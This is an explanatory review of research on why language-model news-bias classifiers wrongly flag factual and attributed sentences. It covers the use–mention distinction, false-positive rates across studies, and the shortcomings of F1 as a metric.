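# Why language models flag factual and reported news sentences as biased

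## What the error is, and the terms needed to discuss it

*Experiments in News Bias Detection with Pre-Trained Neural Transformers* (Menzner and Leidner, 2024) describes a news sentence about a Gallup poll which said that women are still more likely to do the laundry, clean the house and prepare meals. Human annotators labelled the sentence unbiased, but a language model marked it as gender bias with a strength of 0.9.

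Media bias is, roughly, the tendency to report a story so that it supports a ready-made narrative, whether or not the journalist means to. This is close to the definition in *BiasScanner* (Menzner and Leidner, 2024), which describes a browser tool that highlights biased sentences in news articles. Researchers increasingly use language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it, to find such sentences. But the models also flag sentences in which a journalist accurately reports a crime, a poll on inequality or another person's words. A reader who trusts the flag will then wrongly suspect the journalist of bias.

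Nobody has settled why language models flag factual and reported news sentences as biased, partly because that description covers at least two different mistakes. Separating them requires terms from philosophy and statistics.

### What a classifier receives and returns

A sentence-level bias classifier built on a language model starts from a written instruction. Menzner and Leidner told their models to act as an expert, defined nine categories of bias (including linguistic, racial, gender and political bias) and showed one example of the desired output. They then gave each model either a block of ten unrelated sentences or a single sentence. For each sentence it judged biased, the model returned a type, a strength score and a short explanation in JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can read. When the instruction asks only for biased sentences, any sentence the model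 leaves out counts as unbiased.

In a zero-shot method, the model works from instructions alone, without labelled examples. Fine-tuning means training the model further on labelled examples of the task. BiasScanner used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Its plug-in extracts the article from the web page, and a server passes the text to the model. The reader then sees highlighted sentences and a report that sorts them into 27 types of bias. The tool also scores the whole article, based on the share of sentences flagged and the average strength of the flags. Wrong flags therefore affect the article's score too, so a careful report that quotes many angry people can score badly.

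In other designs, the model reads a whole article and picks out passages. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) had models copy verbatim any text likely to trigger one of nine cognitive biases in a reader, with a one-sentence rationale for each. A model given the whole article can learn who is speaking from an earlier paragraph, which a model given only one sentence can't see.

### Whose claim is it?

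Much of a newspaper's content consists of other people's claims. Reported speech is a sentence that quotes or paraphrases what another person said or wrote. Attribution is the part of the sentence that names the source, such as "the minister said". The author's own voice is what the journalist asserts, rather than what a source asserts.

Philosophers distinguish between using words, which means making a claim with them, and mentioning words, which means referring to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives a pair of examples. Someone who writes that Jim went to Paris uses the name to talk about a man. Someone who writes that "Jim" has three letters mentions the name to talk about the word itself. The philosopher W. V. Quine took a strict view of mention. In 1940 he wrote that logic must treat a whole quotation as a single sign, "whose parts count for no more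 than serifs or syllables". He later compared replacing a name inside quotation marks to replacing the "cat" in "cattle". If Quine was right, a classifier that flags an insult inside quotation marks is making the same sort of mistake as a filter for the word "cat" that flags "cattle".

News prose can use and mention the same words at once. The encyclopedia cites a New York Times report in which an appeals court said that some statutory language "makes no sense". The reporter mentions the court's words and also uses them to finish the sentence. Philosophers call this mixed quotation, and it is common in newspapers. Indirect speech is even less like Quine's sealed box. If a writer says that Quine said that quotation has a certain anomalous feature, there are no quotation marks, and the words after "that" describe quotation in the ordinary way. Strictly, the writer uses those words, but attributes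 the claim to Quine without making it. According to *use and mention*, a page at Simon Fraser University, popular newspapers often omit quotation marks even in clear cases of mention. The encyclopedia says the distinction between use and mention is easy to illustrate but surprisingly hard to define in a way all sides would accept.

Researchers who build language systems use a looser notion of mention. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, count attributed language as mention, along with talk about words as words. They also point out that mentioning words is related to, but distinct from, being committed to their truth. Commitment matters most for journalism, and a simple test for it is whether the newspaper would have to print a correction if the claim turned out to be false.

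Take an invented councillor, Reed, and an invented rival, Cole.

- *Councillor Reed is a thief.* The journalist makes the accusation in the author's own voice and answers for all of it, including the contempt in the noun.
- *"Councillor Reed is a thief," Cole said.* The journalist is committed to Cole's having said these words. If Reed never stole anything the sentence is still accurate. If Cole actually said "careless with money", it is not.
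- *Cole said that Councillor Reed had stolen public money.* The journalist is committed to Cole's having said something to this effect, and has chosen the wording.
- *Cole's claim that Councillor Reed is a thief is false.* The journalist is committed to Cole's having made the claim and to its being untrue. The insult is there in full, and the journalist rejects it.
- *A court convicted Councillor Reed of theft on Tuesday.* The journalist asserts the verdict in the author's own voice. There is no source whose words could pass for the journalist's, and no insult either, though the sentence probably hurts Reed more than Cole's remark does.

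Each of these sentences contains a word for stealing, but the journalist calls Reed a thief in only one. A classifier that relied on vocabulary would have little basis for telling them apart.

A paraphrase can be biased even when it is attributed. If the journalist had written that Cole "revealed" that Reed had stolen public money, the newspaper would have been presenting the theft as fact. If the journalist had written that, according to Cole, "the disgraced councillor" had stolen it, a reader could not tell whether "disgraced" was Cole's word or the journalist's. It would be reasonable to flag either version, but it would be a mistake to flag the plain version with "said" because the accusation is harsh.

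### Two errors that look like one

A classifier that flags Cole's quoted remark as though the journalist had made it has misidentified the speaker. That error can't explain a flag on the conviction, which the journalist asserts without quoting anyone. In that case, the classifier has mistaken an unpleasant fact for slant.

Models wrongly flag both sentences that report someone's speech and sentences that state facts directly. Writing about BiasScanner, Menzner and Leidner described the flagging of neutral sentences "with embedded radical quotes" as a common error. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found the same error in RoBERTa, a smaller and older kind of language model, after fine-tuning it on posts and headlines about the Israel–Palestine conflict. It flagged headlines that only attributed a statement to a politician, such as one that opened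 with Netanyahu's name and a colon. Menzner and Leidner's model comparison includes an example of the other error, a sentence that reports nobody's speech and describes hundreds of white nationalists lining the streets of Charlottesville, some waving Nazi flags. Human annotators called it unbiased, but a model flagged it because it could seem "a negative portrayal of this group".

These are easy to conflate, and Menzner and Leidner arguably did so. They noticed models flagging bare facts, findings about prejudice in society, and objective reports of criminal or unethical acts, and conjectured that a single weakness was responsible, an inability to tell language from talk about language and to handle reported speech. That could explain the error on Cole's remark, but it is hard to see how it explains the one on Charlottesville.

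Newer models still make this error. Fettach and De Bie tested six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, and all six flagged two passages in an article where human annotators had found no bias triggers. The models marked a factual claim that the journalist had attributed to a public health agency as an illegitimate appeal to authority, and a plain death toll as negativity bias. One article can't show how often this happens. The death toll is the clearer example, because the agency flag is slightly unusual. The models had evidently recognized that there was a source, and they flagged the journalist's reliance on it. They also lacked some of the annotators' instructions. The annotators used a codebook that states "Quoting an expert is not itself a trigger", while the models were given a one-line definition of each bias.

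The distinction affects which fixes can work. Menzner and Leidner proposed removing embedded quotations before the model judges a sentence. That might prevent the error with Cole's remark, but not with the sentence about the conviction, which contains no quotation. The Gallup sentence fits both descriptions because the journalist attributes the finding to a poll and the finding is unwelcome. We therefore cannot tell from that sentence alone which error the model made.

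Lexical bias is slant that comes from word choice, as when a journalist calls someone a "thief" though no court has convicted them. Informational bias is slant that comes from which facts or quotations the journalist includes, however they are worded.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a sentence that the model marks as biased although the human label says it is not. The definition depends on the human label, which can be unreliable when a sentence reports someone else's words. Banik and colleagues gave their annotators an example of unbiased writing, a sentence on the Palestinian death toll that ends with "the Gaza Health Ministry said", and explained that the attribution kept the journalist neutral. Yet their example of bias against Palestinians includes a post that quotes the singer Idan Raichel attacking them, and that quotation is also attributed. A model that flags every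 harsh quotation would be right to flag Raichel's and wrong to flag Netanyahu's.

With that caution, here is how BiasScanner did on 1,468 sentences from BABE, a collection of news sentences that experts have labelled.

| | Model flagged it | Model did not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts labelled it biased | 576 (true positives) | 154 (false negatives) | 730 |
| Experts labelled it unbiased | 214 (false positives) | 524 (true negatives) | 738 |

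The false-positive rate is the share of all unbiased sentences that the model flags, here 214 out of 738, or 29%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 576 out of 790, or 73%. Recall is the share of biased sentences that the model finds, 576 out of 730, or 79%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.76. The base rate is the share of sentences in the collection that carry the label "biased", and in this one it is almost exactly half.

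Precision depends on the base rate, which may well be much lower in ordinary news than in a research dataset. If 100 of 1,000 sentences were biased, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, BiasScanner would find 79 of the biased sentences and also flag 261 of the 900 unbiased ones. Precision would fall from 73% to 23%, even though the model had not changed. The false-positive rate does not change with the base rate in this way, so it better measures how a classifier treats neutral reporting.

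Papers on bias detection tend to lead with F1, which can badly mislead on this question because it does not include true negatives. A program that flagged every one of these 1,468 sentences would have an F1 of 0.664. GPT-4, working zero-shot on the same sentences, had a slightly lower F1 of 0.659, even though it flagged only 69 of the 738 unbiased ones, about 9%.

### Four explanations

Research suggests four explanations for the apparent false positives, more than one of which may apply. Models may confuse mentioning a claim with making it, as Gligorić and colleagues found when they tested models on counterspeech, which answers hateful or false claims and often repeats them to reject them. Models may also react to charged words and subjects regardless of context, as Banik and colleagues concluded from the labels that "terrorist" and "occupation" drew. The task may be badly specified, so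 that the verdict depends on whose definition of bias is in the prompt. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) found that changing the definition shifts people's ratings of the same articles and generally shifts models' ratings more. Finally, some of the flags may be right, because a journalist can slant a story with a sentence that is true, neutrally worded and properly attributed.

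## How often classifiers flag sentences that people judged neutral

In published tests, classifiers flag from 3% to 100% of the sentences that human annotators judged neutral, depending on the model, the prompt and the dataset. Few of the papers report a false-positive rate, but most give enough figures to calculate one.

### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2

Menzner and Leidner ran their model comparison on MBIC, a collection of 1,700 statements from eight US news outlets. The outlets range from AlterNet and HuffPost on the left to Breitbart on the right, with Reuters and USA Today in the centre. Menzner and Leidner dropped the statements on which the annotators had reached no decision and kept the other 1,551, of which the annotators had labelled 1,018 biased and 533 not biased.

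They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now several generations old, first with the sentences in blocks of ten and then with each sentence alone. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 50 blocks for the first test and on 50 single sentences for the second. The last column of the table, MCC, measures overall accuracy and is explained below.

| Model | Sentences sent | Neutral sentences flagged | Recall | F1 | MCC |
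|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | in tens | 460 of 532 (86%) | 95% | 0.790 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | singly | 370 of 533 (69%) | 93% | 0.809 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | in tens | 100 of 289 (35%) | 79% | 0.802 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | singly | 82 of 519 (16%) | 54% | 0.662 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | in tens | 138 of 532 (26%) | 73% | 0.780 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | singly | 415 of 533 (78%) | 99% | 0.823 | 0.35 |
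| Llama 2 | in tens | 241 of 532 (45%) | 57% | 0.630 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 | singly | 525 of 535 (98%) | 99.8% | 0.793 | 0.09 |

The fine-tuned models have fewer sentences because Menzner and Leidner took out the training examples first. (The counts they print for Llama 2 on single sentences add up to 535 neutral ones, two too many.)

GPT-4 wrongly flagged three times as many neutral sentences when it was given sentences one at a time, which made it much worse for a journalist worried about a false accusation of bias. It also missed only 15 biased sentences instead of 279. Menzner and Leidner describe the change as an improvement because F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

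Menzner and Leidner suggest that the other sentences in the prompt matter because a model may judge a sentence relative to its neighbours, so it doesn't flag a mild sentence that appears next to a rant. Asking for the biased sentences in an "article" of one sentence may also imply that there is something to find. Neither idea explains why GPT-3.5 flagged fewer neutral sentences when it saw them one at a time.

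### A good F1 for flagging everything

A program that flagged all 1,551 sentences would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 1,018 / 1,551, or 0.656. Its F1 would be

2 × 0.656 × 1 / (0.656 + 1) = 0.79.

When Llama 2 saw sentences one at a time, it flagged all but ten of the neutral ones, and its F1 was 0.793. GPT-4, given blocks of ten sentences, flagged only about a quarter of the neutral sentences but had a lower F1. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 that saw single sentences had the lowest false-positive rate, 16%, and the second-lowest F1.

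*LLM BiasScope* (2026) compares three smaller classifiers on the test portion of BABE, the expert-labelled collection on which BiasScanner had a false-positive rate of 29%. One of them, toxic-bert, had a recall of 100% and a precision of 55.9%. Since 55.9% is also the share of biased sentences in the test set, toxic-bert must have flagged every sentence, yet its F1 was still 71.7%.

Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, used a measure that is harder to fool, the Matthews correlation coefficient or MCC. It takes in all four cells of the table of right and wrong answers:

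MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are true and false positives, and TN and FN are true and false negatives. A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1 and a random one has an MCC of about 0. By convention, a classifier that flags everything also gets 0. By this measure, GPT-4 did better with blocks of ten (0.45) than with single sentences (0.35), the opposite of what F1 suggests.

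### Changing the prompt

Menzner and Leidner also tried variations on their prompt, using GPT-3.5 and blocks of ten. With the original prompt the model flagged 460 of the 532 neutral sentences. Most changes made little difference:

- Without the worked example, it flagged 468.
- With clearer wording and steps, it flagged 439.
- With a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, it flagged 446.
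- With the instructions at the start of the user's message, and not in the separate system message where developers usually put them, it flagged 486.

Of the changes in wording, deleting the definitions of bias reduced the number of flagged neutral sentences the most. GPT-3.5 then flagged 344 neutral sentences, or 65%, while its recall fell from 95% to 88%. Without definitions, the model made up its own categories, such as "negative bias", "spin" and, once, "bias against Bernie Sanders". The nine definitions may have given it more reasons to flag a sentence. However, this was a single run, and Menzner and Leidner warn that chance variation in the models' output could have moved the results either way.

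GPT-3.5's best F1 across the variations was 0.793, the same score it would get by flagging every sentence.

### Three flagged sentences and the reasons the models gave

Menzner and Leidner print three neutral sentences that they thought a model had arguably been wrong to flag.

- **The wax worm.** A study in a scientific journal found that microorganisms in the wax worm's gut help it to digest plastic. Llama 2 called this "reporting-level context bias", with a strength of 0.5, because the article described one study without broader context or other research.
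- **The Gallup poll.** The model that flagged the finding about women and housework wrote that the sentence "reinforces traditional gender roles" and implies that the tasks are inherently feminine.
- **The Charlottesville march.** The model filed its complaint about a negative portrayal under reporting-level context bias too, with a strength of 0.7.

The conjecture that models cannot tell language from talk about language best fits the Gallup poll sentence. The model's stated reason is roughly what we would expect if it mistook a report of inequality for an endorsement of it. The wax-worm sentence also reports someone else's finding, but Llama 2 flagged it for missing context, which is true of almost any sentence on its own. It did not treat the finding as the journalist's own claim. The Charlottesville sentence doesn't report anyone's speech, so one cause may well not explain all three.

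If complaints about context were the main problem, removing the context categories from the prompt should have helped a lot. Menzner and Leidner tried this, because MBIC's isolated sentences cannot supply the context that those categories require. They deleted the definitions of both kinds of context bias, along with that of cognitive bias. GPT-3.5 then flagged 426 neutral sentences, down from 460. That is a small fall, and it suggests that the model usually found some other reason to object. (Llama 2, which flagged the wax-worm sentence, might have responded differently.)

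A better example for the conjecture appears elsewhere in the paper, where Menzner and Leidner noticed that a sentence could be flagged as "fake news" merely for mentioning fake news. This is very close to confusing mention with use, but they don't say how often it happened.

Some of the "false" positives are probably correct. One MBIC sentence says that the elimination of air travel "strikes particularly close to the homes of" four senators, all of whom had flown extensively, sometimes on private jets. The annotators called it unbiased. GPT-3.5 flagged it for suggesting hypocrisy, and the sentence is hard to read any other way. Menzner and Leidner list this case as debatable but still count it as an error, so the true error rates are probably somewhat lower than the ones they report.

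### The same model on two collections

*Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* (Menzner and Leidner, 2024) repeated the exercise with a new prompt and two other collections. The prompt defined the 27 types of bias that BiasScanner uses and gave two example sentences for each. Most of the texts given to the models were 10 to 30 sentences long. One collection was BABE, which *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022) introduced with 3,700 labelled sentences. The other was BASIL, which contains 300 complete articles from the New York Times, HuffPost and Fox News.

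One study fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 on different data, including articles that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose, and compared them with GPT-4 and the original GPT-3.5.

| Model | Neutral sentences flagged in BABE (of 738) | Neutral sentences flagged in BASIL (of 3,307) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69 (9%) | 489 (15%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 205 (28%) | 654 (20%) |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on MBIC | 203 (28%) | 1,276 (39%) |
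| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on BASIL | 212 (29%) | 1,043 (32%) |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on BABE | 214 (29%) | about 1,120 (34%) |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on BABE, BASIL and synthetic articles | 319 (43%) | 1,062 (32%) |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on synthetic articles | 482 (65%) | 1,277 (39%) |

GPT-4's rate of 9% on BABE is far below the 26% and 78% on MBIC, even though BABE includes the MBIC sentences. The version of GPT-4, the prompt, the length of the texts and the labels all differed between the tests, with BABE's labels coming from trained experts.

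The new definitions of bias probably account for little of the difference. When Menzner and Leidner put the older, coarser definitions back into the new prompt for GPT-3.5, its false-positive rate rose only from 28% to about 31% on BABE and from 20% to about 22% on BASIL, going by the precision and recall they report. The rest of the change could have come from any of the other differences in setup, so it would be a mistake to quote 78% or 9% as "GPT-4's false-positive rate" without describing the test setup.

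GPT-4 was the most cautious model on both collections, yet its precision fell from 0.85 on BABE to 0.43 on BASIL. On BABE about one flag in seven was wrong, and on BASIL more than half were. Much of the fall comes from the base rate. Half the BABE sentences in the test were biased, compared with a fifth of those from BASIL. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

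precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If GPT-4 had kept its BABE recall (54%) and false-positive rate (9%) on BASIL, it would have found 443 of the 823 biased sentences and flagged 309 of the 3,307 neutral ones, for a precision of 0.59. BASIL's lower share of biased sentences would therefore have been enough to reduce precision from 0.85 to 0.59. Precision fell further, to 0.43, because GPT-4 missed a larger share of the biased sentences and flagged a larger share of the neutral ones on BASIL. Menzner and Leidner think differences in annotation may partly explain the poor results there.

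A small additional test better isolates the effect of the base rate. Menzner and Leidner tried Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released while they were writing, on a few hundred sentences. Their figures imply that it flagged about 11% of neutral sentences in both BABE and BASIL, but its precision still fell from 85% on BABE to 47% on BASIL. A drop in recall explains some of that fall.

Ordinary news probably contains even less bias than BASIL. Horych and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Horych that, on average, only 10% of sentences in a sample of news articles were biased. If GPT-4 made errors at its BASIL rates on 1,000 such sentences, it would flag 44 biased sentences and 133 neutral ones, so about three out of four flagged sentences would be neutral. Even with its higher recall on BABE, GPT-4 would need a false-positive rate below 6% for half of its flags to be correct.

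### Do newer models miss more than they wrongly flag?

On BABE, most recent classifiers miss more biased sentences than they wrongly flag neutral ones. In *MABPD*, Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to look for bias in 4,121 sentences from an expanded version of BABE. It flagged 136 of the 1,822 neutral sentences and missed 1,057 of the 2,299 biased ones. They also tested a larger model, Qwen-3.5 122B, on 1,000 sentences. Its precision was 93.5% and its recall 69.9%, which implies about 27 wrong flags and 168 misses. Their full system, in which several agents debate each text, was more balanced, with 288 wrong flags and 341 misses on all 4,121 sentences.

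Small fine-tuned models show the same tendency. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) examines two versions of RoBERTa trained on BABE. In the test set, bias-detector wrongly flagged 37 neutral sentences and missed about 111 biased ones. DA-RoBERTa, which first had extra training to adapt it to the subject, wrongly flagged 12 and missed about 165. The paper gives their false-positive rates as 15.6% and 5.7%, but those figures are shares of a sample chosen for closer analysis. Out of all 441 neutral sentences in the test set, the rates are 8% and 3%.

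In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) asked GPT-5-mini directly whether each of 3,673 BABE sentences was biased. Its recall was 85% and its precision 74%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 538 sentences and missed about 270 biased ones. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 29%, the same as BiasScanner's, even though GPT-5-mini is a much newer model. The larger GPT-5 seems to have made the opposite error on a different task, where Banik and colleagues found that it tended to default to "Unbiased" when the text was subtle or belonged to a rare category.

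At least half of the sentences in BABE are biased, however, so error counts on it include more missed biased sentences and fewer wrongly flagged neutral ones than they would if bias were rarer. The last two columns of this table show the results expected for 1,000 sentences, 100 of them biased, if each model's error rates stayed the same.

| Model | Neutral sentences flagged in BABE | Biased sentences missed in BABE | Wrong flags per 1,000 | Misses per 1,000 |
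|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | 46% | 84 | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 46% | 67 | 46 |
| Qwen-3.5 122B | 6% | 30% | 55 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29% | 15% | 260 | 15 |
| bias-detector | 8% | 20% | 76 | 20 |
| DA-RoBERTa | 3% | 30% | 24 | 30 |

False alarms outnumber misses for every model except DA-RoBERTa. So models that seem to flag too few sentences on the benchmark could still produce mostly false alarms on newspaper text.

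Haak and Schaer also had GPT-5-mini rank sentences in lists of ten, from most to least biased. They turned the rankings into scores and counted a sentence as biased if its score was above average. The implied false-positive rate was lower, about 24%, with almost the same recall. However, a cut-off at the average will tend to mark about half of any collection as biased, which suits BABE but would work badly on ordinary news.

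All of these rates may make the models look more accurate than they are. BABE has been public for years, and Haak and Schaer point out that a model may have seen its sentences and labels in training and be recalling the answers.

Horych and colleagues' results also show that scores depend heavily on the set-up. They tested 13 models, nearly all now old, on BABE. GPT-4 Turbo had an MCC of about 0.7 without examples and 0.83 with two labelled examples and explanations. GPT-4's MCC is only 0.48 when calculated from the counts in Menzner and Leidner's tests on BABE. Horych and colleagues had asked only about lexical bias, which is a narrower question.

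Three open models then labeled sentences by majority vote, producing 48,330 examples that were used to train a RoBERTa classifier. This classifier found a larger share of the biased sentences than one trained on human labels, but its precision was lower. Developers who use models to produce training data may therefore be passing on a tendency to over-flag.

F1 scores are available for more recent models, but false-positive rates are not. Fettach and De Bie measured how well six models from 2026 identified which cognitive-bias triggers an article contained. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.62 without examples and from 0.64 to 0.69 with ten examples. The two human annotators scored 0.745 when compared with each other, so the best models came fairly close to human agreement.

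### Nobody has counted reported speech

None of these studies counts errors on reported speech separately. Menzner and Leidner write that models "sometimes" flagged factual statements and "occasionally" flagged findings about prejudice, but give no numbers.

Joshi and colleagues come closest to breaking down the wrong flags by type. They write that their system wrongly flagged mainly factual reports about partisan politics and neutral coverage of emotive events such as disasters and crimes. That description fits both reported speech and plain fact. They sorted 100 of the system's misses by hand and published the share due to each cause, but did not do the same for its 288 wrong flags.

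A useful count would need to cover both the neutral sentences that a model wrongly flagged and those it correctly left alone. Suppose 40 of the 69 sentences that GPT-4 wrongly flagged on BABE (58%) contained reported speech. If 60% of the neutral sentences it did not flag also contained reported speech, the count would be no evidence that reported speech causes the error. One person could probably sort all 738 neutral sentences in that test in a day or two.

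## The view that models confuse mentioning a claim with making it

Nobody has counted how many wrongly flagged sentences contain reported speech, but there is good reason to expect that many do. To correctly classify a sentence in which a journalist quotes an accusation, a classifier has to identify who made the accusation. That takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can lead the classifier to attribute the accusation to the journalist.

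### Four steps

Take another invented sentence about the councillor:

*Cole said on Monday that auditors believe Councillor Reed stole public money.*

A classifier must find the source of the claim. That is easy here because Cole's name is next to "said". Real articles often refer to the source as "he" or "the company", and the name may be several paragraphs back.

The model must also determine how much of the sentence the attribution covers. If the sentence continued "and the council suspended Reed on Tuesday", most readers would take the suspension as the journalist's own report, although the grammar allows it to be part of what Cole said. In a long quotation, the journalist may name the speaker once and then quote three more sentences, so a classifier that is given only the last one receives "He has robbed this town for years" without any attribution.

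Then it must keep nested sources apart, since Cole is passing on what other people think. Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie dealt with this in *Annotating Expressions of Opinions and Emotions in Language* (2006), which describes how they marked up opinions in news articles. In the annotation guide for their collection, MPQA, a nested source is a list of people that always begins with the writer. Applied to the sentence about Reed, the scheme gives three lists:

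| What the sentence conveys | Source |
|---|---|
| Cole spoke on Monday | writer |
| Auditors believe that Reed stole the money | writer, Cole |
| Reed stole the money | writer, Cole, auditors |

Readers have only the journalist's word for what Cole said, and only Cole's word for what the auditors believe.

Finally, the classifier must judge only what the author is committed to, which in this sentence is that Cole made the remark. The newspaper would owe a correction if Cole had not said it, but not if the auditors turned out to think Reed was honest. The theft is the most striking claim in the sentence, but the journalist is only reporting what Cole said the auditors think.

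Training may also teach models to ignore the difference between mentioning a claim and making it. Gligorić and colleagues point out that researchers who build hate-speech datasets typically ask annotators whether a text *contains* hateful or disrespectful language. An accurate report of an insult does contain such language, so a model trained on their answers would learn to detect harsh words, whoever said them.

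### The counterspeech experiment

The main measurement of this confusion comes from counterspeech, not news. Gligorić and colleagues took 1,826 pairs of texts, each with a harmful statement and a reply that rejects it. In one pair, a post calls the COVID vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply says this is inaccurate and explains what the vaccine does. The reply has to repeat some of the post to answer it. The longest run of words shared by the two texts in each pair averaged 3.4 words.

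The models did two tasks. In one, the prompt defined use and mention and asked the model to answer with a single letter whether a text was a use or a mention. In the other, the prompt asked whether the text was hateful, or whether it was misinformation. Every reply counted as a harmless mention, so a model made an error whenever it called a reply "use", "hateful" or "misinformation".

| Model | Hate-speech replies taken for use | Misinformation replies taken for use | Replies flagged as hateful | Replies flagged as misinformation |
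|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 8.1% | 11.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 23.4% | 8.9% | 10.2% |

GPT-4 mistook mention for use in about a fifth of the replies, even when given the definitions. The models tested are now outdated, and they had to answer without reasoning first. But the experiment shows that capable models of the time often made this mistake, on texts where two human annotators found no such ambiguity when they checked a sample of 160.

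The hate-speech figures are less precise than you would expect from 1,826 pairs. Gligorić and colleagues report GPT-4's rate as 20%, plus or minus 8.6 percentage points. Every rate in their hate-speech detection results is a multiple of 1/90, so those results are probably based on about 90 replies.

Comparing the models casts some doubt on the view. GPT-3.5 Turbo mistook far fewer mentions for uses than GPT-4 did, partly because it leaned towards answering "mention", an answer it also gave for half of the posts that really did spread misinformation. Still, it wrongly flagged more replies than GPT-4, and twice as many in the case of misinformation.

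### Does the misreading cause the flags?

Gligorić and colleagues looked for a link between the two errors in individual replies. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies as harmful when it had got the use–mention question wrong, compared with 4.5% when it had got the question right. They concluded that the errors propagate from one task to the other.

The link is only a correlation, and it could arise because some texts are harder than others. For example, one reply in the collection responds to a complaint about Islam in schools by asking "What do you mean by being forced fed?" and adding that the writer has seen nothing like it. The reply is short and indirect, so a model might get it wrong on both tasks without either mistake causing the other. The link is strong for misinformation (16.0% against 4.2%), but for hate speech alone the difference is smaller (12.5% against 6.9%) and chance could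 easily produce it (p = 0.37).

The percentages raise another doubt. GPT-4's overall rate of 10.2% for misinformation should be a weighted average of 16.0% and 4.2%, which is possible only if about half of the replies belong to the misread group. But GPT-4 misread 23% of them. The rates for the two GPT-3.5 models also imply a group of about half, although one misread 34% of the replies and the other only 8%. Perhaps Gligorić and colleagues sorted all three models' answers by one common set of difficult replies, and not by each model's own mistakes. They do not say so, and there may be another explanation. If they did sort them this way, the comparison shows little more than that models make more mistakes on difficult replies.

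Even if the result is taken at face value, misreading a reply is neither necessary nor sufficient for wrongly flagging it. GPT-4 cleared 84% of the replies it misread and wrongly flagged some that it read correctly. A separate experiment provides better causal evidence. Gligorić and colleagues used the prompt to teach models the difference between mentioning a claim and making it, and wrong flags fell.

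### Identity, vaccines and quotation marks

If models simply failed to work out who was speaking, the subject of the quarrel shouldn't matter much. It did matter. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies that answered hatred of Jewish people, 5% for Muslims, 2% for LGBT+ people and about 1% for women and for migrants. (The rate for people of colour was 9%, which could be as little as one reply in eleven.)

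GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar pattern. It also caught 98% of the hateful statements about Jewish people but only 54% of those about migrants, so it was more likely to flag statements about some groups, whether hateful or not. Disabled people were an exception. The model caught 96% of the hateful statements about them and wrongly flagged only 4% of the replies, which shows that a model can detect most hatred of a group and still rarely flag people who defend that group.

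For misinformation, Gligorić and colleagues compared the words in replies that models flagged with those in replies that models cleared. They report that "vaccine", "mRNA", "gene" and "therapy" were more common in the flagged replies, while "fake", "lying" and "misleading" were more common in the cleared ones. They concluded that models do better when the writer rejects a claim forcefully. However, their printed formula defines the two groups the other way round. This is probably a misprint, but their conclusion depends on it being one.

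If this explanation is right, news should be harder for models than counterspeech. Someone replying to a false post can call it a lie, but a journalist reporting on Cole usually writes "said" and leaves readers to decide, so the text contains fewer clues that the writer doesn't share the view.

The models generally did worse when quotation marks were present, even though these are the clearest sign of mention in written English and should help a model that misses subtler signs. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of hate-speech replies with quotation marks and 7% of those without. For misinformation, the rates were 25% and 10%. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people use quotation marks to repeat the most severe language, which would mean that the quoted words affected the models more than the marks did.

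The samples are tiny. All the hate-speech percentages for quoted replies are multiples of one-seventh, so GPT-4 probably flagged two replies out of seven, and one fewer would have halved the rate. The misinformation percentages fit a sample of about 20. A total of about 27 replies is too few to conclude that quotation marks make a newspaper look more biased.

### Do models keep track of who believes what?

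*Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on how models handle language about language, still lists their ability to tell mentions from uses as an open question. But several studies have tested a related ability, keeping track of whose belief a sentence reports.

The test closest to news reporting, in *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025), used 280 sentences from FactBank, a collection of news text in which annotators marked every event and how certain each source was that it happened. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the writer presents it as fact that Trurit made the statement. Trurit presents the phasing out as fact, but the writer doesn't indicate whether it is happening. To recover a nested belief like Trurit's, a model must identify the source, link it to the right event and label how certain the source is.

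Murzaku and Rambow tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025. The better version of their set-up used a separate program to mark the events first. OpenAI's o1 had the best F1 score for the author's own beliefs, at 78.9%, and DeepSeek R1 had the best for nested beliefs, at 25.3%.

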